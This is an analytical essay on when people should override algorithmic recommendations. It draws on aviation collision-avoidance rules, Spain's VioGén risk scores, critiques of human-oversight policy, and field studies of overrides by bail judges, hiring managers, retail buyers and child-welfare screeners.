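Discretion also allows bias. Sunstein, in a lecture reproduced in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), draws on studies of American bail decisions to argue that judges give too much weight to the current charge and are influenced by how well-groomed a defendant looks in his mugshot. Exceptions may also go to those best placed to ask for them. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* (Psyche), Huq imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to them, the appeals add errors that benefit only the rich.

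### Broken legs

Meehl recognised one kind of case in which a person can predict better than the formula. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance of his going near zero. Writers on prediction now use "broken leg" for any decisive fact that the user knows and the formula lacks. The dialysis catheter in the sepsis case is an example, since it makes the fluids dangerous even if the man does have sepsis.

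Defenders of strict rules accept such exceptions but think that users find far too many. The standard for overriding a recommendation is demanding. Of the 100 identical patients, 30 do not have sepsis, so a nurse who picks out 20 because they feel "different" improves accuracy only if more than ten of those 20 are free of it. That is over 50 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent she could expect by picking at random. If missing a case of sepsis is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she needs to be right about more than 80 per cent of them.

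Most of the facts that make a case feel special are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Some, like the minor charge that leads a judge to release a dangerous defendant, are already in the formula, so the user counts them twice. Others, like the mugshot, should count for little. Feeling sure is not enough to justify deviating either. When a clinician says "this one is different", Meehl proposed recording how often such claims turn out to be correct, and ignoring them if they do no better than the actuarial table. He therefore closed with the line "always the actuary will have the final word". The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, saying that experts should sometimes hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

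Meehl's test is fair, but it requires records that few deployers keep, and it evaluates all of a clinician's exceptions together. A nurse might have poor hunches about who has sepsis and still be right every time she makes an exception because she sees a dialysis catheter. It is better to write a known broken-leg exception into the protocol, so that dialysis patients are exempt whichever nurse is on duty. The number of facts that only the user knows may also shrink. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic records, whereas in 1986 Meehl was describing software that could barely recognise printed characters.

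### Collision-avoidance advisories

Pilots work under one of the strictest rules about following a machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (ACAS or TCAS) that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their advisories so that they complement each other.

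On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on converging courses over Überlingen in southern Germany. As Learmount recounts from the flight recorders, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. Their collision-avoidance system then issued an advisory to climb, but they kept descending, and the controller's repeated instruction may have reinforced that decision. The 757's crew had received an advisory to descend and followed it immediately, so both aircraft were descending towards each other. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the collision killed all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757.

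The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed their advisories, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports. But the Tupolev's crew had not broken a clear rule. A pilot's guide described the collision-avoidance system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority. The investigators also blamed ambiguous international regulations and failings at Skyguide, the Swiss company controlling the flights, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave advisories precedence over controllers.

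The British version of the rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports being clear of conflict. Pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would jeopardise the aircraft. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, gives terrain and stalling as examples. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also leaves the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

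Seeing the other aircraft does not count as an exception. The European regulator EASA issued a bulletin because some manuals could lead crews to think that it did. Pilots may misjudge what they see, or be looking at a different aircraft from the one that triggered the advisory. Deviating also disrupts coordination between the two aircraft. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* warns that a crew that ignores its advisory limits what the other aircraft's system can do, and leaves that aircraft less protected than if the first one had no system at all. Even a skilled pilot's sensible choice to descend can cause a collision if the other crew is descending too.

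A strict rule does not ensure compliance. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of collision-avoidance advisories as followed. The figure improved markedly 12 seconds after the advisory, so some crews were slow rather than unwilling, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA, pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. They thought they had a broken-leg case, in which they knew a decisive fact that the system did not, and the rule exists partly because pilots are so often mistaken about that. Airbus has responded with a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the advisory.

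### Raising a risk level but not lowering it

Spain's VioGén restricts users less, since the current directive lets police raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) explains that higher scores lead to patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, while lower scores mostly lead to follow-up calls.

The case for a one-way rule depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. Suppose that leaving a woman in danger without protection is 15 times as bad as protecting one who was safe. Protection is then justified whenever the risk of serious violence exceeds 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. An officer needs only some reason to think the risk is above that figure to add protection, but has to be confident that it is below that figure to withdraw protection, which a calm conversation on the doorstep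 can hardly establish.

Some evidence suggests that police judgment errs towards too little protection. In a study of domestic abuse cases, Grogger (2024) found that police grading missed 88.8 per cent of the victims who later suffered serious repeat violence, while his best models missed between 24 and 28 per cent. But he had trained the models to weight a missed victim 5, 10 or 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, so much of the improvement may come from flagging more people. The models were only moderately good at distinguishing victims who later suffered serious violence from those who did not. Given one of each, the best model would rank the pair correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

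Officers seldom change the VioGén score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) gives the same figure from Eticas, which had limited data, and both figures may come from the same source. Both predate the 2025 directive. The figure doesn't show whether officers checked the scores they kept. Either way, the power to raise a risk level can have corrected at most one score in twenty, so it can't make up for a system that misses many women in danger.

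A one-way rule also has drawbacks for other women. Police have a limited number of patrols, so an officer who raises one woman's level out of caution may take protection from another who needs it more. If many officers did this, police could no longer use the "high" level to decide where to send a patrol first.

### When a strict rule is defensible

Collision avoidance suits a strict rule unusually well. A crew has only seconds to respond, too little time to work out whether the advisory is right. Two crews must make matching choices, so each must be able to count on the other. Engineers can measure the target directly, because it is the distance between two aircraft. Pilots rarely have relevant private information, apart from knowledge of hazards like terrain and stalling, for which the rule already makes an exception.

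Coordination can justify a strict rule even where the system's decisions are no better than the user's. Either aircraft in the Überlingen collision could have climbed, as long as the other descended. Time pressure is a weaker reason because a hurried user cannot check whether the advice is good, so it supports a strict rule only if someone has tested the system thoroughly beforehand. The other two conditions matter because, when they hold, the deployer can decide whether to trust the system or the user almost entirely by comparing their average accuracy.

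The sepsis protocol meets few of these conditions. The nurse has minutes rather than seconds, no second patient depends on her following the alert, and she can see things that the record lacks. VioGén's officers often have hours, and they meet the woman in person. An upward-only rule lets them act on what they learn from her only where doing so is unlikely to get her killed. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing any automated rule in a similar way, by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Coglianese and Lai are more favourable to automation in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), but they also want officials to decide case by case whether to adopt an algorithm, and to do so only where it demonstrably improves on what people do now.

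### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A system can accurately predict the wrong thing. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* argues that Viogén undervalues psychological violence and emphasises physical violence, and that in 2021 only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it. If Eticas is right, more accurate forecasts of physical assault would do little for a woman whose partner controls her money and follows her to work. Recht argues more generally that whoever chooses the measure of success has already decided which method will win, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits the measure leaves out. Sunstein (2022), who favours algorithms, concedes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that what they are used to predict may itself reflect discrimination.

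Defenders of strict rules can reply that a wrong target is a reason to change the target, not to let each user choose their own. Police officers also have targets, but these are unwritten and can differ. One officer may try to prevent deaths and another to avoid wasting patrols, and a woman can't know which of them will answer her call. When a ministry builds its target into software, critics can identify it, as Eticas did. A single correction then applies to every woman who reports, while an override helps only the woman whose officer notices the problem.

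This is a good reply where outsiders can examine the system and someone will act on what they find. Spain did not meet that condition when The New York Times investigated VioGén in 2024. The government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to outside audit, according to the copy of the Times report in the AI Incident Database. Until that changes, a woman whose risk the system underestimates has to rely on the officer who takes her statement to raise her risk level, and a rule against doing so would remove her only means of correction.

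## The case that individual discretion is the wrong safeguard

Those who want the nurse free to withhold the fluids and those who want the protocol to bind her both make the patient's safety depend on what she does at the bedside. Some critics think the debate should focus instead on the managers who chose the software, or on the patient, who had no say in any of these decisions.

### Oversight that nobody has tested

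In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack.

An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve". Discretion gives the official real power, but people often use it badly. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and that London police thought a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. Policies that call for meaningful human input depend on officials understanding the system and weighing all the evidence themselves. But explanations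 can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and people give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights without noticing.

Green doubts that training can fully prepare staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than those same staff. This objection is weaker where users have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a nurse who is worse than the software at detecting sepsis can still see that a patient has a dialysis catheter.

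Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and due process, so it required a list of warnings and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the same concerns the court had. By appealing to judges' discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to use.

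*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. It advises anyone who hears the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the answer.

Green wants agencies to supply that evidence before they use a system. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, an agency would have to justify the system in writing, considering how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm largely take over decisions that need little judgment, and he would keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved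 their decisions.

The agency would also have to test the proposed oversight, first on laypeople, who are quicker to recruit, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The public or an elected body would review the results and could refuse approval. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

A hospital could run such a test on simulated patients, including some for whom fluids would be dangerous, and count how often nurses withheld them. If most nurses gave the fluids anyway, the hospital could not claim that their right to refuse made the protocol safe.

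### Moral crumple zones

An institution that relies on a nurse to catch errors can also blame her when she misses one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human instead protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for failures she could barely control.

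One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The operators were acting on false information from a control room that other people had designed, and managers had left a clogged pipe in service for weeks. Newspapers still blamed "human error", and supporters of strict rules could cite the shutdown as a disastrous override.

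Formal standards can also put blame on the user. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

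In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled its built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

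A right to override can make this worse, because it makes every outcome look like the user's choice. People can blame the nurse both for following a wrong alert and for rejecting a correct one.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the press noticed. Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Mock-jury experiments test liability more directly.

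### Twelve doubtful assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached conclusions similar to Green's. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* rejects twelve assumptions about human oversight and gives a counterexample to each.

| Assumption | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
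| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automated advice does not influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
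| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic flight control |
| Operators have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a flawed system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge Watson for Oncology |
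| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading a score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The Uber safety driver was watching a television show on her phone |
| Operators have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff issued debt notices without proper review |

The exam regulator's advisory group commented on the algorithm as a whole, so the group's weakness is poor evidence about officials who decide single cases. Poland's job centres are better evidence that operators may lack authority. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules allowed advisers to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

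The assumption that people and machines work better together rests on the hope that machines will handle routine work and people the exceptions. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that such combinations can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the machine down and their biases make it less consistent. The two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to systems that only give advice, however. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down by itself, so the pilots had to stop an action under way, whereas a nurse can reject an alert by not acting on it.

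The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, compared tax and welfare records to find people who had been overpaid. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but management rewarded them for the number of notices issued. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Users who are completely free to deviate may therefore still do what they think their employer wants.

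The EDPS still supports human oversight. It wants operators to have a way to intervene, enough information, real authority and suitable intentions, and it expects organisations to make this possible. It also recommends a proposal by Laux (2023) to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased, for instance by rotating them, having several people decide together and letting courts review the result.

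### The person the decision is about

Most of the twelve assumptions concern the operator. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, considers this focus misplaced. Ji is most concerned with whether the people being judged can still understand, challenge and influence the decision, whereas oversight researchers usually ask whether a judge, physician or caseworker exercises sound judgment with AI support.

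A conscientious Polish adviser might have moved a jobseeker to a better category. But the adviser's override gave the jobseeker no way to argue that the categories themselves were wrong, or that she needed training for a different kind of work.

Ji focuses mainly on life-shaping choices, such as careers, where people are still working out what they want. A ranking can narrow what they think is possible before they choose. Ji therefore wants institutions to record the assumptions behind recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and offer second chances when a recommended path fails. These measures suit careers better than emergencies, since a patient in shock cannot renegotiate a sepsis protocol, but the hospital could still consult dialysis patients when it writes the protocol.

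### Contestation and appeal

The most direct remedy for the person affected is contestation, or challenging a decision to have it changed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse, in which the person accepts that the decision was correct and looks for a way to get a different one. A loan applicant refused because of a debt seeks recourse if she pays it off and applies again, but contests the refusal if she says the debt was never hers.

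A loan applicant who wants to contest a decision needs evidence as well as an explanation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines an applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot check it. Stewart proposes a right to submit altered data and see whether the outcome changes, without access to the model's inner workings. If the lender requires 0.80, the applicant could remove a disputed debt and see whether her score passes. She would also need somewhere to appeal, clear standards for when an appeal succeeds, and a remedy if she wins.

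This test works less well when a person made the final decision, because it would show what the score would have been but not what the loan officer would have done with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people who contest such decisions also need to understand how the human used the recommendation.

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of the gap, and the coding may add to it, because a case counted as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case.

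Most people never appeal. The health policy organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals, against 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. If one in nine of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, more errors went unchallenged than were corrected on appeal. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, and some appeals may have succeeded only because a missing document arrived.

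The design of an appeal system may affect how well it works. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, but 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF relays a possible explanation from government inspectors. Medicare Advantage alone has an independent body that automatically reviews every refusal the insurer upholds, which gives insurers a reason to check their own decisions first.

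### The defenders' reply

Defenders of discretion can answer that an appeal comes after the harm. If the man's lungs fill with fluid, his family can complain and the hospital may change its protocol, but only the nurse could have prevented the harm. Green makes the same criticism of data-protection rights to human intervention after an automated decision, because they rely on people who have already been harmed to ask for help.

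Institutions also act through individuals, and the people who run the tests, read the complaints and decide the appeals can defer to a score as easily as a caseworker can. Sometimes the institution itself is the problem. Robodebt's managers wanted more notices, so a review by those managers would hardly have stopped the scheme. An official who refused to send an unfounded notice would have spared at least one person. Green's requirement of outside approval partly addresses this, but a council that approves a system before its launch never sees the individual notices.

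Overseers may also need discretion to be morally responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) treat genuine moral responsibility as a central reason for human oversight. They warn that software that restricts an overseer's options may undermine this responsibility when the software's recommendations are wrong.

Green does not want to remove human oversight either. He acknowledges an evaluation which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He objects that most agencies assume, without checking, that their own staff will do the same.

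### Where the views are compatible

A hospital can accept Green's demand for testing and still let the nurse refuse a recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes meaningful human control as a property of a whole system, including its design, training, use and review. The system must respond to relevant facts and human reasons, and a responsible person or institution must understand its capabilities and effects. An operator who challenges an automated priority contributes to this control, and so does a community that challenges how a triage system assigns categories.

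In the sepsis case, the hospital could test the alert with nurses before using it, exempt known dialysis patients, and let a nurse withhold fluids from a patient whose record is incomplete. It could give patients access to a person with authority to reconsider, as Olenski asks. It could also log what the screen showed when the nurse decided, so that an inquiry would not blame her for missing something she could not have seen.

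The balance between relying on the nurse and relying on appeals should depend on how much time there is and whether the harm can be undone. A welfare office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, provided the claimant can manage until then, so a good appeal system can correct many of its errors. An emergency department, however, needs someone who can stop the fluids before they do damage.

If tests showed that nurses' refusals harmed more patients than they helped, Green would not accept those refusals as a safeguard, but someone who defends discretion on grounds of conscience or responsibility might still want nurses to be free to refuse.

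## Do deviations improve decisions?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its nurses' refusals help patients. It can set aside every case in which a nurse followed the system, because the decision would have been the same without her. What remains is simple arithmetic:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (user's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on those cases)

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, an accuracy of 90 per cent, and a user overrides 80 of the decisions. If the system was wrong in 50 of those 80, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 new ones, so accuracy rises to 92 per cent. In the formula, that is 0.08 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.02. If the system was wrong in only 30 of them, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 50, so accuracy falls to 88 per cent. When a user overrides a yes-or-no decision, she is right exactly when the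 system is wrong, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides improve decisions overall only when the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

The user's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, so someone who is less accurate than the system on average can still improve its decisions. But she has to choose well which cases to override. If she picked 80 at random, she could expect only 8 errors, and she needs 40 to break even. This gets harder as the system improves. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, so even a user who catches all 10 lowers accuracy if she overrides more than 20.

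The threshold changes when one error is worse than the other. If missing sepsis is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 80 per cent for a nurse who withholds treatment after an alert and falls to 20 per cent for one who starts treatment without an alert. With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. For prices or numerical estimates, the size of each error matters.

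### Experiments in retail

To apply the formula, a deployer needs to know how both decisions would have turned out, but usually only one is carried out. Two companies worked around this problem by ignoring staff decisions at random.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied an American retailer of car parts. Its software flagged products that sold too poorly to keep in stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the trial, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overall, the overrides reduced profits by 5.77 per cent.

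For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profits by more than 23 per cent. A new part has no sales history from which software can forecast demand, but the buyers talked regularly to manufacturers, who know how a new part is selling before retailers do. This is because owners of cars under warranty get replacement parts through dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. Most parts were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones. The results suggest that the retailer should let its buyers override the software only for new parts.

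*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the other company, Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country, and the price takes effect unless a manager changes it. Managers know about fashion trends that are hard to encode as data, but they can only lower prices, and they have to apply the same discount in every country.

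For the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to rank the managers' price cuts by their expected effect on profit margins. They took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and randomly blocked some of these cuts for 15 days without telling the managers who proposed them. Prices rose by 30 per cent, revenue fell by 60 per cent and profit rose by 237 per cent. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because the baseline was small, since the managers' prices would have lost money on some of these products.

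The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked managers' price cuts for 13 days, regardless of forecast quality. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, prices rose by 14 per cent and revenue fell by 38 per cent, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the cuts with better forecasts reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping the company. Profit seemed to rise when cuts with worse forecasts were blocked, but this result was not statistically significant. Two weeks may also be too short to judge discounts meant to clear stock before the end of a season.

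In both companies, the average effect of overrides was a poor guide to policy. Some overrides helped and others hurt, and the company could tell many of them apart in advance from the product's age or a forecast.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Experiments like these are harder to run in a court. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court will find out whether he misses a hearing or the police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody learns whether that was necessary. A simple count of mistakes is therefore misleading, because detaining someone against the algorithm's advice never appears to be wrong, while releasing someone against its advice sometimes does.

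In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, since published in the Review of Economic Studies, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant separately on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release, 54 per cent of those to detain, and 18 per cent overall.

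Some judges release more people than others because they weigh liberty and risk differently, so a judge's release rate does not measure how well they predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the judge had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

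The judge had detained some of those low-scoring people, so their outcomes were missing. But cases in this court go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges working at similar times see similar defendants. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate what that share would have been if the court had released everyone in the group. The estimate was 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating this for other scores gave them a benchmark for every judge.

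By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, judges raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people.

These results depend heavily on the extended line. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. The conclusion that most judges did worse still looks sound, because the researchers drew the line in several ways and got similar results. In one version, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The number of judges who did better is less certain. The standard error is about 6 percentage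 points, so a dozen of the 62 judges could have done better, or almost none.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seemed to differ in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which are poor predictors of misconduct, and more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which is a better predictor.

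The weaker judges also overreacted to events in other cases. When police arrested a defendant in an unrelated case for a serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference.

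A court that wanted to give discretion only to its better judges would struggle to identify them. Counting overrides would not help, since the better judges and the rest overrode equally often. Measuring each judge's results would also be difficult. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. A hospital ranking its nurses this way would probably have far fewer overrides to analyze.

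The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything during it. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a nurse or a police officer who meets the person and can ask questions.

### Exceptions in hiring

Employers have the same problem as courts, because they never find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a computerised test for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Half of the workers in these jobs leave within about three months, after weeks of paid training, so the researchers measured success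 mainly by how long people stayed.

Once a workplace adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. But managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available, or a red applicant when a yellow or green one was. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have better workers. Instead, across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. This held even when the researchers compared managers who worked at the same workplace and had similar applicants.

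The companies had not assigned discretion at random, so other explanations are possible. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. However, the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

They also found a partial substitute for the missing outcomes in applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same workplace in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, but only 4 per cent longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, and the second estimate was imprecise. The evidence against hiring red applicants is therefore much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellow ones.

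### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 an algorithm has helped them with a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

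For some time the software miscalculated certain inputs, often recording a zero instead of a higher number, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports to see whether staff had noticed.

Staff could largely tell wrong scores from correct ones, especially when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, so they distinguished false labels from correct ones but still acted on most of the false ones.

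The investigations suggest that staff were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But these figures cover only the reports that staff chose to investigate, so the study cannot show how many children staff wrongly left without help.

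The hotline staff had advantages that the bail judges lacked. They heard the call, and when a score was based on wrong data, they could find the correct data in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the algorithm was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Errors in the data were also easier to correct than ordinary forecasting errors. When a score is based on correct data but the forecast is wrong, the records may not reveal the error.

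### Users with no extra information

In a laboratory, researchers can give the user the same facts as the system. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles and received a recommendation for each, from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were almost identical across the two sources. Some participants had to accept the recommendations, while others could change them.

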